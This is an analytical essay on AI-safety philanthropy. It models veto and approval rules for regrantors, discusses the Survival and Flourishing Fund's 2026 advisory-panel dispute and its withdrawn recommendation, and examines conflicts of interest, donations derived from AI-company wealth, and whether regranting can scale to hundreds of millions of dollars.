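An intermediate rule could require support from two or three of the 20 regrantors instead of one. Requiring two would cut the chance of funding the harmful project from 64% to 26%, and requiring three would cut it to 8%. Requiring a second signature rarely blocks a good project when many regrantors know it. But if only two regrantors know a founder, and each wrongly turns down a good project 20% of the time, the founder's chance of funding falls from 96% when either can approve to 64% when both must. Manifund's programme exists largely to find people like this founder, so requiring two signatures on every grant would damage the part of regranting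 that other funders find hardest to copy.

### Shared mistakes and shared information

All these figures assume that people make mistakes independently, but regrantors who read the same websites and trust the same experts often won't. In the middle column below, everyone follows one shared judgement half the time and judges independently otherwise.

| Result | Independent errors | Shared half the time | Always shared |
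| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any of 20 can approve: harmful project gets money | 64% | 35% | 5% |
| All of five must approve: good project survives | 33% | 56% | 80% |

Shared errors improve both results, but only because the group behaves like fewer people, and they remove the main advantage of having many funders. If any one of five funders can support a good project and each misses it 20% of the time, all five will miss it 0.03% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% of the time when their errors are always shared. Mowshowitz fears this will happen with new donors who give through cautious regranting organisations, which he expects to make "correlated mistakes". A donor who pays for independent judgement will therefore get more strange projects that turn out well and more that do damage.

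Sharing information is more useful because it can improve each person's judgement. If a conversation reduces each regrantor's chance of backing the harmful project from 5% to 1%, the chance that anyone backs it falls from 64% to 18%, even if the remaining errors are independent. If it reduces each reviewer's chance of rejecting a good project from 20% to 5%, the chance that all five approve rises from 33% to 77%.

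Regrantors on a public website can get some of this benefit by reading each other's comments. Silence is harder to interpret, because the others may have rejected the project, never seen it, or hoped that someone else would pay. Bostrom and colleagues add that discussion takes time and may not produce agreement, and that the facts in dispute may be dangerous to share.

Regrantors who can't talk to each other can still raise their own standards. Before funding a project, a regrantor can ask what it would mean if everyone else had looked at it and said no. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, most projects are neither very good nor very bad, and a typical error in judging one is 1 unit. Someone deciding alone should fund any project they estimate to be worth more than zero. With two people deciding independently, the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1.

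The higher threshold helps a lot when four people are actually considering a project. If the project's true value is −1, the chance that at least one of them funds it falls from 50% to 9%. If its true value is +1, the chance falls only from nearly 100% to 94%. But if only one person has heard of the good project, the higher threshold cuts its chance of support from 84% to 50%. Regrantors should therefore be much more cautious about a project that has been seeking money all year than about a former student whom nobody else has met.

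As *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues, it is a mistake to treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw inherent in agents. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people sometimes invoke the curse to stop someone else from acting. A regrantor who hears this objection should ask how many people have examined the project and what they know about it.

The model also assumes that the project has one true value, which everybody is trying to estimate. AI-safety donors often disagree about values and politics as well as facts. If one evaluator wants public protests against AI companies and another thinks such protests are wrong in principle, a veto gives one side the decision without correcting anyone's estimate.

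### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisory panel

This kind of disagreement disrupted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. In the S-process, one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get a grant recommended, but the evaluators' choices are legally only advice. The fund publishes recommendations and doesn't distribute grants (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, pays the grants to for-profit companies and helps arrange others.

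SFC takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to arrange. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), it can decline to arrange a grant, and is most likely to do so when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefits. In 2026 it asked outside organisations it already trusted for advice on 30 to 35 proposed grants. They could give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, and add comments. Nine organisations took part, and four agreed to let SFC name them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

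Early messages to evaluators and speculation grantmakers described the panel as voting on grants, with the power to approve or veto them. SFC now says that the panel never had decision-making power and that its staff were confused about the panel's role. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake.

It mattered which description was right. If any one of nine organisations could block a grant, and each independently opposed a good project 20% of the time, only 13% of good projects would survive. If blocking required a majority of the nine, 98% would survive. With an advisory panel, the result would depend on how SFC used the advice. An evaluator who didn't know which rule applied couldn't tell whether a controversial application was worth several hours of work.

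Zach, an evaluator, also complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* about confusing new eligibility policies, some of which aimed to exclude a large share of "advocacy" projects. He thought the policies wasted evaluators' time, left various groups uncertain about their position and might make the fund miss good grants. A second evaluator wrote that the fund had suggested they wait to publish about their greatest concern until it settled its policy in September. The evaluator didn't name the concern, but it may well have been the eligibility policies.

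On 9 September Ashkie acknowledged many of these problems. According to Manifund, he wrote that the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators", and that SFC had not arranged some of the grants that evaluators recommended. SFC explained that it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

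SFC has a reasonable case for refusing. It is responsible for these grants, whereas an evaluator's job ends with the round. A single campaign that encouraged violence could also hurt every other group the fund supports. The rule about violence is fairly easy to apply, because someone can read what the applicant has published.

Predicting which work will coarsen public debate is much harder. Two careful people could read the same campaign plan and disagree about whether it would persuade voters or enrage them. The rule could also conflict with the published priorities of Tallinn, the fund's main donor. These include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, and supporters of such measures will probably have to campaign against companies that oppose them.

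The evaluators' strongest complaint is that SFC settled its policy after they had done most of their work. SFC could have avoided much of the trouble by publishing the rule before applications closed in April, or by checking for excluded projects before anyone evaluated them.

The way SFC shared the panel's opinions also made them less useful. It usually told evaluators how many organisations were for and against a grant, but shared individual responses only with its staff and the funders. Keeping the responses private lets organisations speak freely about their peers, but an evaluator who learns only that three organisations oppose a project can't tell whether they know something important or just dislike its politics.

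SFC expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more upheaval, because more grants would then carry serious risks. If that happens, applicants will need to know why they were refused. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives no feedback to applicants it doesn't recommend, so an applicant with an evaluator's support but not SFC's might never find out.

### The withdrawn recommendation

On 3 October, the fund withdrew its recommendation for the AI-alignment researcher John Wentworth. It called his public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", and said the funders would pay him nothing beyond his speculation grant.

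The fund holds that donors should not have to support someone whose public conduct they find unacceptable, and they hadn't known about the statements when they agreed to the grant. That is a good reason for donors to keep their own money, but it doesn't show that the evaluators were wrong about the research. If the fund often acts this way, applicants may avoid saying unpopular things in public, including things that donors would benefit from hearing.

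A late withdrawal also harms the recipient more than an early refusal, because by then the recipient may have turned down other money or hired someone. The fund could reduce this harm by checking applicants' public statements before announcing anything. It could also say in advance what conduct would lead it to withdraw.

### Refusing your own money and blocking someone else's

Lightcone Commons has no procedure for evaluators or donors to block another donor's grant. Habryka expects its members to have very different worldviews, and thinks they will do more good if they can still criticise each other's plans and split the cost of projects they agree on. Lightcone can refuse to handle a payment, but the donor can usually make the grant directly, so the platform relies mainly on persuasion to prevent bad grants.

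With enough independent donors, this arrangement is fully exposed to the unilateralist's curse, but it is also the hardest for one nervous person or organisation to block. Whether it suits a particular project depends on how much harm the project could do.

Manifund can refuse any grant, which gives the programme a central check. In the earlier example with 20 regrantors, a checker who recognised half of the harmful projects would reduce the chance of funding one from 64% to 32%. If the same checker wrongly refused 5% of good projects, the programme would lose only those. One competent check before payment can therefore prevent many of the harmful grants that a large panel would, while blocking far fewer good ones. But the programme then depends heavily on one checker's judgement, including its blind spots, so it is sensible that Manifund usually defers to its regrantors in ordinary disagreements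 about quality.

When a very large donor withdraws from a cause, the effect can be as great as a veto, even though other donors remain free to fund it. Good Ventures, the foundation Moskovitz and Tuna started in 2011, withdrew from some causes in 2024. Zach says it is often happy for more flexible donors to fund good projects that it won't. But most AI-safety donations come from this couple, so when they leave a cause, its organisations may be unable to raise a comparable sum elsewhere. A grant from a well-known foundation also looks like an endorsement, which gives the foundation more reason than an individual regrantor to avoid controversial work. These reputational limits will harm the field less if some other large donors don't share them.

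### Which grants need a veto?

The case for a veto depends on how much harm a bad grant could do and how well reviewers can recognise bad grants. Suppose regrantors want to fund 100 projects, five of which are harmful. A reviewer with a veto stops 80% of the harmful projects and 20% of the good ones. That prevents four harmful grants but also 19 good ones, so the veto is worth having only if a harmful grant does more than 4.75 times (19/4) as much harm as a good grant does good.

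If the reviewer instead sees only ten projects already flagged as risky, including four of the five harmful ones, a veto with the same accuracy stops 3.2 harmful grants and 1.2 good ones on average. The veto can then be worthwhile even if a harmful grant does less than half as much harm as a good one does good. SFC was therefore right to ask its panel about 30 to 35 grants instead of all 200 or so proposals.

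Most regrants should need only the legal check that any charity must make, not a veto or a formal warning. If a $15,000 stipend or a small interpretability experiment fails, the donor loses the money and the recipient loses some time. Another approval step would slow down every such grant to prevent a fairly small loss.

A warning suits projects that informed people disagree about, such as a protest campaign or a benchmark that might help companies build more powerful models. A critic could have three days to object in writing, and the regrantor would have to reply before paying. This would correct some factual mistakes without letting the most pessimistic critic block the grant. For a large grant of this kind, the programme could also ask for a second regrantor's signature.

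Some projects could do severe, irreversible harm, such as work that would spread dangerous biological methods or tools for attacking hospitals' computers. No regrantor should be able to approve such a project alone. The programme could send the proposal to three specialists and require two to approve it. If each has an independent 5% chance of approving a harmful project and a 20% chance of rejecting a good one, the panel would approve fewer than 1% of the harmful projects and about 90% of the good ones. Specialists trained in the same field may make the same mistakes, so the real results would probably be worse. The panel should apply a narrow written test, meet a deadline and give the applicant a reason when that is safe.

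An applicant vetoed by one programme can still apply to others. If 13 funders each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly backing a dangerous project, there is a 49% chance that at least one will fund it. Funders therefore need to warn each other about the few projects that could do severe harm, and to share their evidence so that others can check it. Sharing a list of everyone they have rejected would be a mistake, because one funder's bad judgement could then lead all the others to reject a good applicant.

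## Conflicts of interest, closed networks and AI-company money

People who warn a funder about a project often work in the same small field, so they may be competing with the applicant for money. FAR AI, for example, advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund's staff on other groups' grants a year after the fund had recommended $919,000 for FAR AI. Even if the advice was excellent, a rejected applicant would have reason to wonder whether competition for funding had influenced it.

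Grantmakers have the same difficulty, because much of what they know about applicants comes from working with them. Evan Hubinger could judge the founder of Timaeus early because he had been the founder's mentor. But a mentor also wants a former student to succeed, and the student's success improves the mentor's reputation.

Many of these people also need money themselves. Ryan Kidd is a Manifund regrantor and runs MATS, which has received grants from Manifund's regrantors. Marius Hobbhahn is also a regrantor, and his organisation Apollo received $335,000 from the programme in 2023. Two evaluators on Lightcone Commons, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raises money from some of the same donors. Manifund also lists Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund, as a Lightcone Commons evaluator, so Lundin could turn down the same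 applicant at both.

Grantmakers also often move between funders. Hazell and Lundin have both done so, and Michael Belinsky left Schmidt Sciences for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Someone who applies to several funders may therefore deal with the same few people, or their former colleagues.

### Declaring a tie and stepping aside

On a committee, a manager with a close tie to an applicant can tell colleagues what they know and leave the vote to them. A regrantor decides alone, so if they step aside, the project loses the supporter who knows it best. A programme could instead ask the connected regrantor to declare the tie and write the case for the grant, then have an unconnected regrantor approve the payment. This might take the second regrantor an hour, and only grants with a close tie would need it.

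The table gives one safeguard from each programme and a problem that the safeguard doesn't prevent.

| Programme | Safeguard | What can still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manifund | Regrantors may fund their own projects, but with extra scrutiny | Two regrantors fund each other's organisations |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | The software ignores evaluators' opinions of their own speculation grants | Their friends on the panel rate those grants generously |
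| Lightcone Commons | Donors can stop following an evaluator they distrust | Donors don't know about a friendship that the evaluator hasn't mentioned |
| Coefficient Giving | A second person must approve a typical grant | The second person relies on an account written by someone with a tie |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed) | Managers declared close ties and by default didn't vote | The public never learns who stepped aside |
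| Corrigibility Research Fund | The manager can't award prizes to himself, his family or his colleagues | He awards one to a close friend who works elsewhere |

Favours between friends are the hardest conflicts of interest to catch. Suppose Ruth and Omar run separate research groups, and each has $100,000 to regrant. Ruth gives Omar's group $50,000, and Omar gives Ruth's group the same. Neither has funded their own organisation, and each grant may look sensible by itself. If the programme publishes who approved each grant, as Manifund does, anyone could spot the exchange, but they still couldn't tell whether Ruth and Omar were trading favours or admired each other's work.

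### Two grants with declared conflicts

In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and several colleagues launched Anthropic.

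The disclosure was unusually frank, and it let readers discount Open Philanthropy's enthusiasm. But Open Philanthropy didn't give the decision to anyone without those ties. That would have been hard in 2017, because few people knew enough about AI safety to judge the grant, and many of them probably knew the Amodeis too.

The second case is Dan Hendrycks's $250,000 regrant to a publication at his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety. Together with his WMDP grant, it makes up about 9% of the money Manifund's regrantors have given away. Because the grants were public, Richardson could question the publication grant, but only after the money had been paid. A regrantor with no ties to the Center might have approved both grants, but could have asked beforehand why its usual donors weren't paying.

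Banning such grants outright would be simpler. A ban would do little harm when the organisation is well known and can raise money elsewhere. It would do more harm when a regrantor had a good idea for a new project that nobody else understood, but the regrantor could still post a proposal and try to persuade another regrantor, as any other applicant must.

### Who hears about the money

Outsiders complain that grants follow friendships in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and a former Long-Term Future Fund manager said something similar about that fund. This pattern is likely because most of the money goes to projects that grantmakers find themselves, partly through people they know. Of the 13 funders in Manifund's main table, only six take general applications: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund.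 Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total for all 13. The share open to outsiders is higher than 8% because Coefficient also has open calls for some kinds of work.

New money may draw more people and organisations to the Bay Area. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the AI boom to shift the centre of philanthropy to Silicon Valley. The OpenAI Foundation's 15 advertised jobs are all in San Francisco. BlueDot moved its headquarters there in 2026 and is building a campus for more than 200 people. Some concentration is reasonable, since several leading AI companies and many safety researchers are in the area, but it becomes a problem when funders treat living nearby as evidence of research ability.

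Outsiders can also lose a lot of time applying. If each of the 548 unsuccessful applicants to grantmaking.ai spent five hours on an application, that adds up to 2,740 hours, well over a year of full-time work, for a round that gave away $1 million. At $50 an hour, that time would be worth $137,000. A 15-minute form like BlueDot's would have cut the total to 137 hours.

Open applications help only if strangers have a real chance. Funders could publish the success rate of applicants whom none of their staff or evaluators knew. On grantmaking.ai, about 6% of all applicants got money. If the rate for strangers was 1%, many of them might reasonably have decided not to spend five hours applying. A lower rate for strangers wouldn't prove unfairness, because people with contacts may also have more experience and better plans. To check whether their plans are better, a funder could ask reviewers who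 don't know the applicants to rate a sample with the names removed.

The GTR AI Safety Fund, based in Berlin, accepts one-to-three-page proposals from people at any career stage in any country, and aims to respond within 21 days. It also takes nominations, which can reach people who would not think to apply.

Scouts can reach such people too, but a scout from a Berkeley research office will mostly know people in Berkeley. Manifund has considered building a database of everyone in AI safety and using language models to suggest who should apply. This might turn up a good researcher whom busy regrantors have overlooked, but it wouldn't find an engineer in Nairobi who hasn't joined the field yet. A funder would need scouts in other places and professions to find that engineer.

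### Public reasons and private references

When regrantors explain their grants in public, strangers can learn what the regrantors look for, and other funders can add money. For example, Neel Nanda gave $8,000 towards Gavin Leech's 2024 review of AI-safety research. Manifund's co-founder mentioned the project in a public forum post, which led Coefficient to pay for the rest.

But people are less honest about applicants in public. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants have a serious problem that former colleagues know about, such as a habit of abandoning projects. Referees might reveal eight of these problems in private but only two in public, so a funder that insisted on public references would miss six more. Private remarks can also be wrong. If referees unfairly criticise five of the other 90 applicants, those five may lose their grants without learning why, and a malicious former colleague faces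 little risk.

A funder can reduce this risk by seeking a second source for any serious accusation and, when the source agrees, giving the applicant a chance to answer it. It can also keep references confidential while disclosing conflicts of interest, by publishing who approved the grant and whether that person has worked with, lived with or received money from the recipient.

Anonymous evaluators, such as the two who served the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026, are harder to check for conflicts of interest. Anonymity protects them from lobbying and angry applicants, but outsiders can't tell whom they know. The fund could ask someone it doesn't employ to review their ties and publish only the conclusion.

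### When donors' money comes from AI companies

These conflicts matter more when the donors made their money from AI. Anthropic employees may soon give large sums to groups that test Anthropic's models, criticise its policies or lobby for laws that bind it. Some already direct other people's money as regrantors, and others will give their own.

Critics think donations from an AI company's employees can influence these groups without anyone threatening them. Employees at the same company hear the same news, have many of the same friends and profit from the company's success, so they will probably like similar projects. They may support research that makes the company's models safer more readily than a campaign to stop it from building them. Research groups would then grow and hire while campaign groups shrink. Newcomers learn the field from the groups that are hiring, and some become grantmakers.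 After several years, few people in the field may want to restrict the company, even though every donor gave sincerely.

Groups that already have the money may also become more cautious. One that depends on donations from Anthropic employees has to think about its budget before publishing a report that could damage Anthropic, even if it publishes anyway. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a drug company pays for studies of its own products.

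The dependence extends well beyond employees. Anthropic's investors in 2021 included Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. All four back funders listed in Manifund's table. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz still have a large stake in AI. In a polemical post on X, Bass (2026) claims that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, that the stock was worth $500 million about sixteen months earlier, and that it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio.

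Bass concludes that METR, which tests AI models, can't risk hurting Anthropic. This overstates how much a donor's Anthropic shares matter. Suppose a donor has 60% of a fortune in Anthropic shares and gives away a fixed percentage of the whole fortune each year. If a damning report cut the share price by 10%, the fortune would fall by 6%, and a $5 million grant would become $4.7 million. The group would lose the whole grant if the donor took offence and stopped giving, so it has far more reason to fear annoying the donor than lowering the share price.

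In a general crash that cut the value of the leading AI companies by about 80%, however, the same donor would lose 48% of their fortune. Chen asks how likely a crash of that size is within two years. One commenter reported a 10% estimate from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Donors who know they could lose this much may hope the boom continues, even when they think AI development should slow down.

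### The case for taking the money

Donors who work in AI know the field well, as Hubinger did when he backed Timaeus. If AI-safety groups refused their money, some of these donors would leave it in donor-advised funds for years, and others would give it to famous charities or universities that need it less. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks would lose salaries, although the shares their funders own have little to do with whether the research results are correct.

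In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, argues that philanthropists should pay for guardrails on AI because governments move more slowly. He says of the AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." Semafor describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives. If they give through it, Coefficient could be using money made from Anthropic to choose which groups are funded to check Anthropic.

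This money does sometimes support work that is uncomfortable for AI companies. Redwood Research, which has received large grants from Coefficient, investigated a breach involving OpenAI's agents. But OpenAI is Anthropic's rival, so a harder test is whether the same donors would pay for an investigation that hurt Anthropic. Critics have suggested tracking the funding of groups that call for binding limits on AI companies. If it grows much more slowly than other safety groups' funding over the next five years, the critics' argument will look stronger, though donors might have good reasons for preferring other groups.

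Money from AI companies raises the issue more directly. The Next Web points out that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all come from the same few firms. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience, and the foundation is hiring someone to make grants for AI model safety. The new grantmaker could do a lot of good, but would be in an awkward position when deciding whether to fund a team that wanted to expose faults in OpenAI's models.

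An independent administrator can help, but the arrangement may not last. In 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, started an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, run by the nonprofit Meridian Institute. The Forum took over the fund after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

The risk also depends on what a group does and how much of its budget comes from one company's people. A group that grades Anthropic's models could survive losing its Anthropic donors if they provide 20% of its income, but probably not if they provide 80%. So a fixed limit on that share makes more sense for such groups than for an ordinary research lab. They would need other donors to meet it. The MacArthur Foundation and its partners have committed $500 million to Humanity AI, partly so that a handful of companies don't make all the decisions. The funders' priorities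 are broader than catastrophic risk, so AI-safety groups can't count on most of that money.

### Giving the shares to a malaria charity

In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it will immediately donate any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies, so that by default neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in these companies (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars this way by the end of 2027.

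The policy deals well with one specific conflict of interest. If Coefficient owned part of a company that sells AI-monitoring software, it would profit from paying advocates to demand a law requiring such software. Once it has given the shares away, it has much less to gain.

Coefficient may still have something to gain from the donated shares, because it has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years. If it planned to give the charity $50 million in some future year and the shares brought the charity $50 million first, Coefficient could cut its own grant and spend the money elsewhere, almost as if it had kept the shares. This is unlikely to influence anyone soon, since the charity doesn't expect cash from the shares for some time. Coefficient could remove the temptation by promising to ignore the shares' value when deciding on malaria grants, but outsiders would find that promise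 hard to check.

The commitment also covers only future investments, not any Anthropic shares that Good Ventures already holds, and the words "by default" allow exceptions. It does not cover the personal investments of Coefficient's staff or the interests of other donors who give through Coefficient. In its September post, Coefficient Giving said many employees of frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Someone who leaves Anthropic to do this may keep Anthropic shares, regardless of what Coefficient does with its own.

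### Refusing the money

According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. Astralis also says that no single donor dominates its pool. It is exploring work on oversight of AI companies, which it can fund without relying on donations from those companies' staff.

As Manifund summarises it, the policy doesn't mention former employees who kept their shares or outside investors who got rich from AI. Excluding everyone with a financial interest in AI would be nearly impossible, because ordinary pension funds hold shares in Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company. Refusing gifts also doesn't limit where else a recipient can raise money. An organisation could get 10% of its budget from Astralis and the rest from Anthropic employees, so anyone judging its independence would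 need to see its full donor list.

Astralis gives up a lot of money for this independence, including gifts from people who know the technology well. Even if it reaches its $100 million target for 2026, it will provide only about 5% of what the funders in Manifund's table expect to give. It also doesn't accept unsolicited requests, so an outsider who wants to investigate an AI company still has to get noticed by Astralis's staff.

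## Whether regranting can grow to hundreds of millions of dollars a year

Most AI-safety funders, unlike Astralis, will accept money made from AI, and they will need more people to decide where it goes. Manifund told donors in 2026 that regranting is "way more scalable" than a foundation, because adding a regrantor is easier than hiring and managing another employee.

Foundations have so far grown much faster than regranting programmes. Manifund's regrantors have given away $5.1 million since 2023, while Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. This is partly because donors have given Manifund so little money. Its regrantors spent $2.0 million of the $2.1 million available for the 2025 round, according to Manifund's data page. The Future Fund, a larger programme, found enough willing regrantors to give away $31 million in a few months. Regranting can evidently reach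 tens of millions of dollars a year, but nobody has tried to regrant hundreds of millions.

Coefficient could grow quickly because a foundation can make bigger grants. It made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. A regrantor with enough money could also give $20 million to a well-known lab, but that grant would need no local knowledge, and Coefficient might have made it anyway.

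### Money per person and money per hour

Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away about $154,000 each in the 2025 round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 12 evaluators directed about $5 million each in 2026. Coefficient expects to give about $13 million for each of its 75 AI staff, which is 87 times as much per person as Manifund's regrantors gave.

But regrantors do this in their spare time. The table converts the figures to dollars per hour, with some guesswork.

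| Programme | Per decider | Per hour of deciding | Per hour, with support staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifund regrantors, 2025 round | $154,000 | $2,100 | $800 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluators, 2026 | $5.3M | $53,000 | $3,000 |
| Coefficient's AI staff, 2026 (expected) | $13M | $17,000 | $6,700 |

The hourly figures assume that regrantors worked five hours a month, the least that Manifund hopes for, over 15 months. They also assume that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators spent 100 hours each, since the official 30 looks too low. For Coefficient, they include the 43 people on its AI teams and assume that a third of their time goes to other work. Hazell (2026) guessed this about his own time there in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. The last column adds a third of Manifund's two staff, all ten people at the Survival and Flourishing Fund's partner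 company, and Coefficient's support staff. It leaves out the roughly 40 people with speculation budgets, who do much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's screening.

Coefficient moves eight or nine times as much money per hour as Manifund's regrantors, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from grant size. Coefficient's recent grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch total about $298 million. Without them, its grantmaking per employee would fall from $13 million to about $9 million. The Redwood and Epoch grants were renewals, so the staff already knew both groups well. Any funder could double its dollars per hour by doubling every grant, so these figures are weak evidence of who chooses better.

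### What $100 million a year would need

The table shows three ways to give away $100 million a year through regrantors. Joel Becker spent about seven hours on each of his small grants in 2023, so the table uses seven hours for a grant of $14,000, roughly the average in Manifund's 2025 round. It uses 15 hours for a $50,000 grant, 60 hours for a $500,000 grant, and three hours of legal and payment work for a grant of any size.

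| Budget per regrantor | Regrantors | Typical grant | Grants | Regrantors' hours | Hours per regrantor | Legal and payment hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | $14,000 | 7,100 | 50,000 | 50 | 21,000 |
| $500,000 | 200 | $50,000 | 2,000 | 30,000 | 150 | 6,000 |
| $5M | 20 | $500,000 | 200 | 12,000 | 600 | 600 |

To give $300 million a year, multiply everything by three except the budgets, the grant sizes and the hours per regrantor.

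The legal work looks manageable. Jay K, a commenter on Muehlhauser's post, pointed out that legal risk and administrative costs rise with the number of grants, almost regardless of their size, and that grants to individuals or people overseas often cost more. Manifund's 5% fee depends on the size of the grant, so it brings in $700 from a $14,000 grant and $25,000 from a $500,000 one. Still, 21,000 hours of work would take about 11 full-time staff, and a 5% fee on $100 million would bring in $5 million, which should be enough to pay them. Manifund has about two staff, so it would have to grow much larger.

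Finding the regrantors would be harder. Marcus Abramovitch roughly estimated that 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety. Even if the true number is twice that, 1,000 regrantors would be more than a third of the field. Many would be funding their colleagues, and it would be hard to find anyone without a conflict of interest to approve the payments.

If the 34 people listed in Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* all agreed and shared $100 million equally, each would have about $2.9 million. Adding everyone with a speculation budget and all 15 evaluators on Lightcone Commons would bring the total to at most 89 people, with about $1.1 million each. That is slightly more than Becker thought he could allocate part-time. So $100 million a year might just be possible with the people funders already trust, but $300 million would require budgets of more than $3 million each.

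Regrantors could also supply the money themselves, as Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes. If 100 employees of AI companies each put in $1 million, a programme would have $100 million without any outside donor having to trust them. This may be the easiest way to reach such a sum, but it selects regrantors by wealth instead of judgement.

### Weaker regrantors or larger budgets

A programme will presumably recruit the best regrantors it can find first, so later recruits will tend to be weaker. In the earlier example, a good regrantor did 9 units of good with a first $100,000, 5 with a second and 3 with a third. Suppose the 300th person on the list would do 4 units with a first $100,000. The programme should invite this person after giving the good regrantors their second $100,000 but before giving anyone a third.

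Late recruits from unfamiliar places may be an exception, since their ideas overlap less with everyone else's. But Manifund would find it harder to assess their judgement, because it would have fewer trusted people to ask about them.

Giving good regrantors larger budgets avoids recruiting weaker ones, but it changes their job. Manifund's guidance favours grants that are local, small and fast, and says that an organisation that has already raised more than $1 million should be known to the big funders. A regrantor with $5 million would struggle to make the roughly 357 grants of $14,000 needed to spend it, so most of the money will have to go to organisations with staff, budgets and fundraisers.

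Regrantors don't always choose famous groups. In April 2026 Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, an early-stage safety group in Sydney. Grants like this justify a larger budget. But Neel Nanda's largest grant in the same round was $200,000 to Forethought, which four other regrantors also funded.

A regrantor with $5 million to give would also need to spend about 12 hours a week on it. Regranting is attractive partly because it doesn't take experts away from their day jobs, but at 12 hours a week it would start to. Regrantors would reasonably want to be paid, and would probably want an assistant to check budgets and references. Their donors would then be funding 20 small foundations. These might still be worth having, because they could disagree with Coefficient and each other, but the programme would face much the same hiring problem as Coefficient.

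### Is money or talent scarce?

Whether more regrantors would help also depends on what the field lacks. Aaron Scher set out four combinations of money and strong applicants in his comment on Muehlhauser's post. The last column of the table applies these combinations to regranting.

| Strong applicants | Money | What Scher thought grantmakers should do | What more regrantors would add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
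| Many | Little | Decide who gets priority, which may not take many people | Little, unless they bring money |
| Many | Plenty | Lower the bar, while avoiding harmful projects | A lot, because good projects are waiting for a decision |
| Few | Little | Do direct work, or perhaps raise money | Very little |
| Few | Plenty | Unclear; perhaps stop hiring and do direct work | Little, unless they bring in people who wouldn't have applied |

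The answer has changed over time. Money was scarce after FTX collapsed, as reflected in the title of the forum post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, evaluators still had many more good applications than they could fund. Mowshowitz wrote in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that he couldn't even fund everything that met his "shut up and take my money" standard.

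By July 2026, Scher thought there was plenty of money but few strong applicants. Jay K replied that there might be many strong applicants, depending partly on how much good one expects from projects that each add a layer of protection.

Both could be right about grants of different sizes. Reviewers in the grantmaking.ai round endorsed 91 small projects, but the round could fund only 33, so small projects still seem to be short of money. Coefficient mostly lacks proposals for large new organisations. The shortage of money for small projects favours more regranting, but funding another 91 of them every month at the July average of about $30,000 would cost $33 million a year. A programme giving away several hundred million a year has to find or create larger projects.

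### Can small grants create founders?

A field's absorptive capacity, the amount of money it can use well, depends mainly on how many capable people and organisations it has. Suppose each new employee costs $200,000 a year, including management and computing. An extra $100 million a year would then pay for 500 people, more than a third of Abramovitch's figure of 1,400, and $300 million would pay for 1,500. Existing groups could also spend more without hiring as many people, by raising salaries or running larger experiments, but each further increase would probably achieve less.

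An essay from the blog *The Counterfactual* argues that research can't absorb billions of dollars, but that films, advertising and political campaigns can, because those industries already exist. It notes that a blockbuster costs $200 million to $300 million to make and market. However, this spending doesn't guarantee an audience. The essay's own example, *The AI Doc*, a well-reviewed documentary with an Oscar-winning director, took $713,480 at American cinemas from about 64,000 tickets. Regrantors would be no better placed than others to pick a blockbuster, and US charity law would keep them out of election campaigns.

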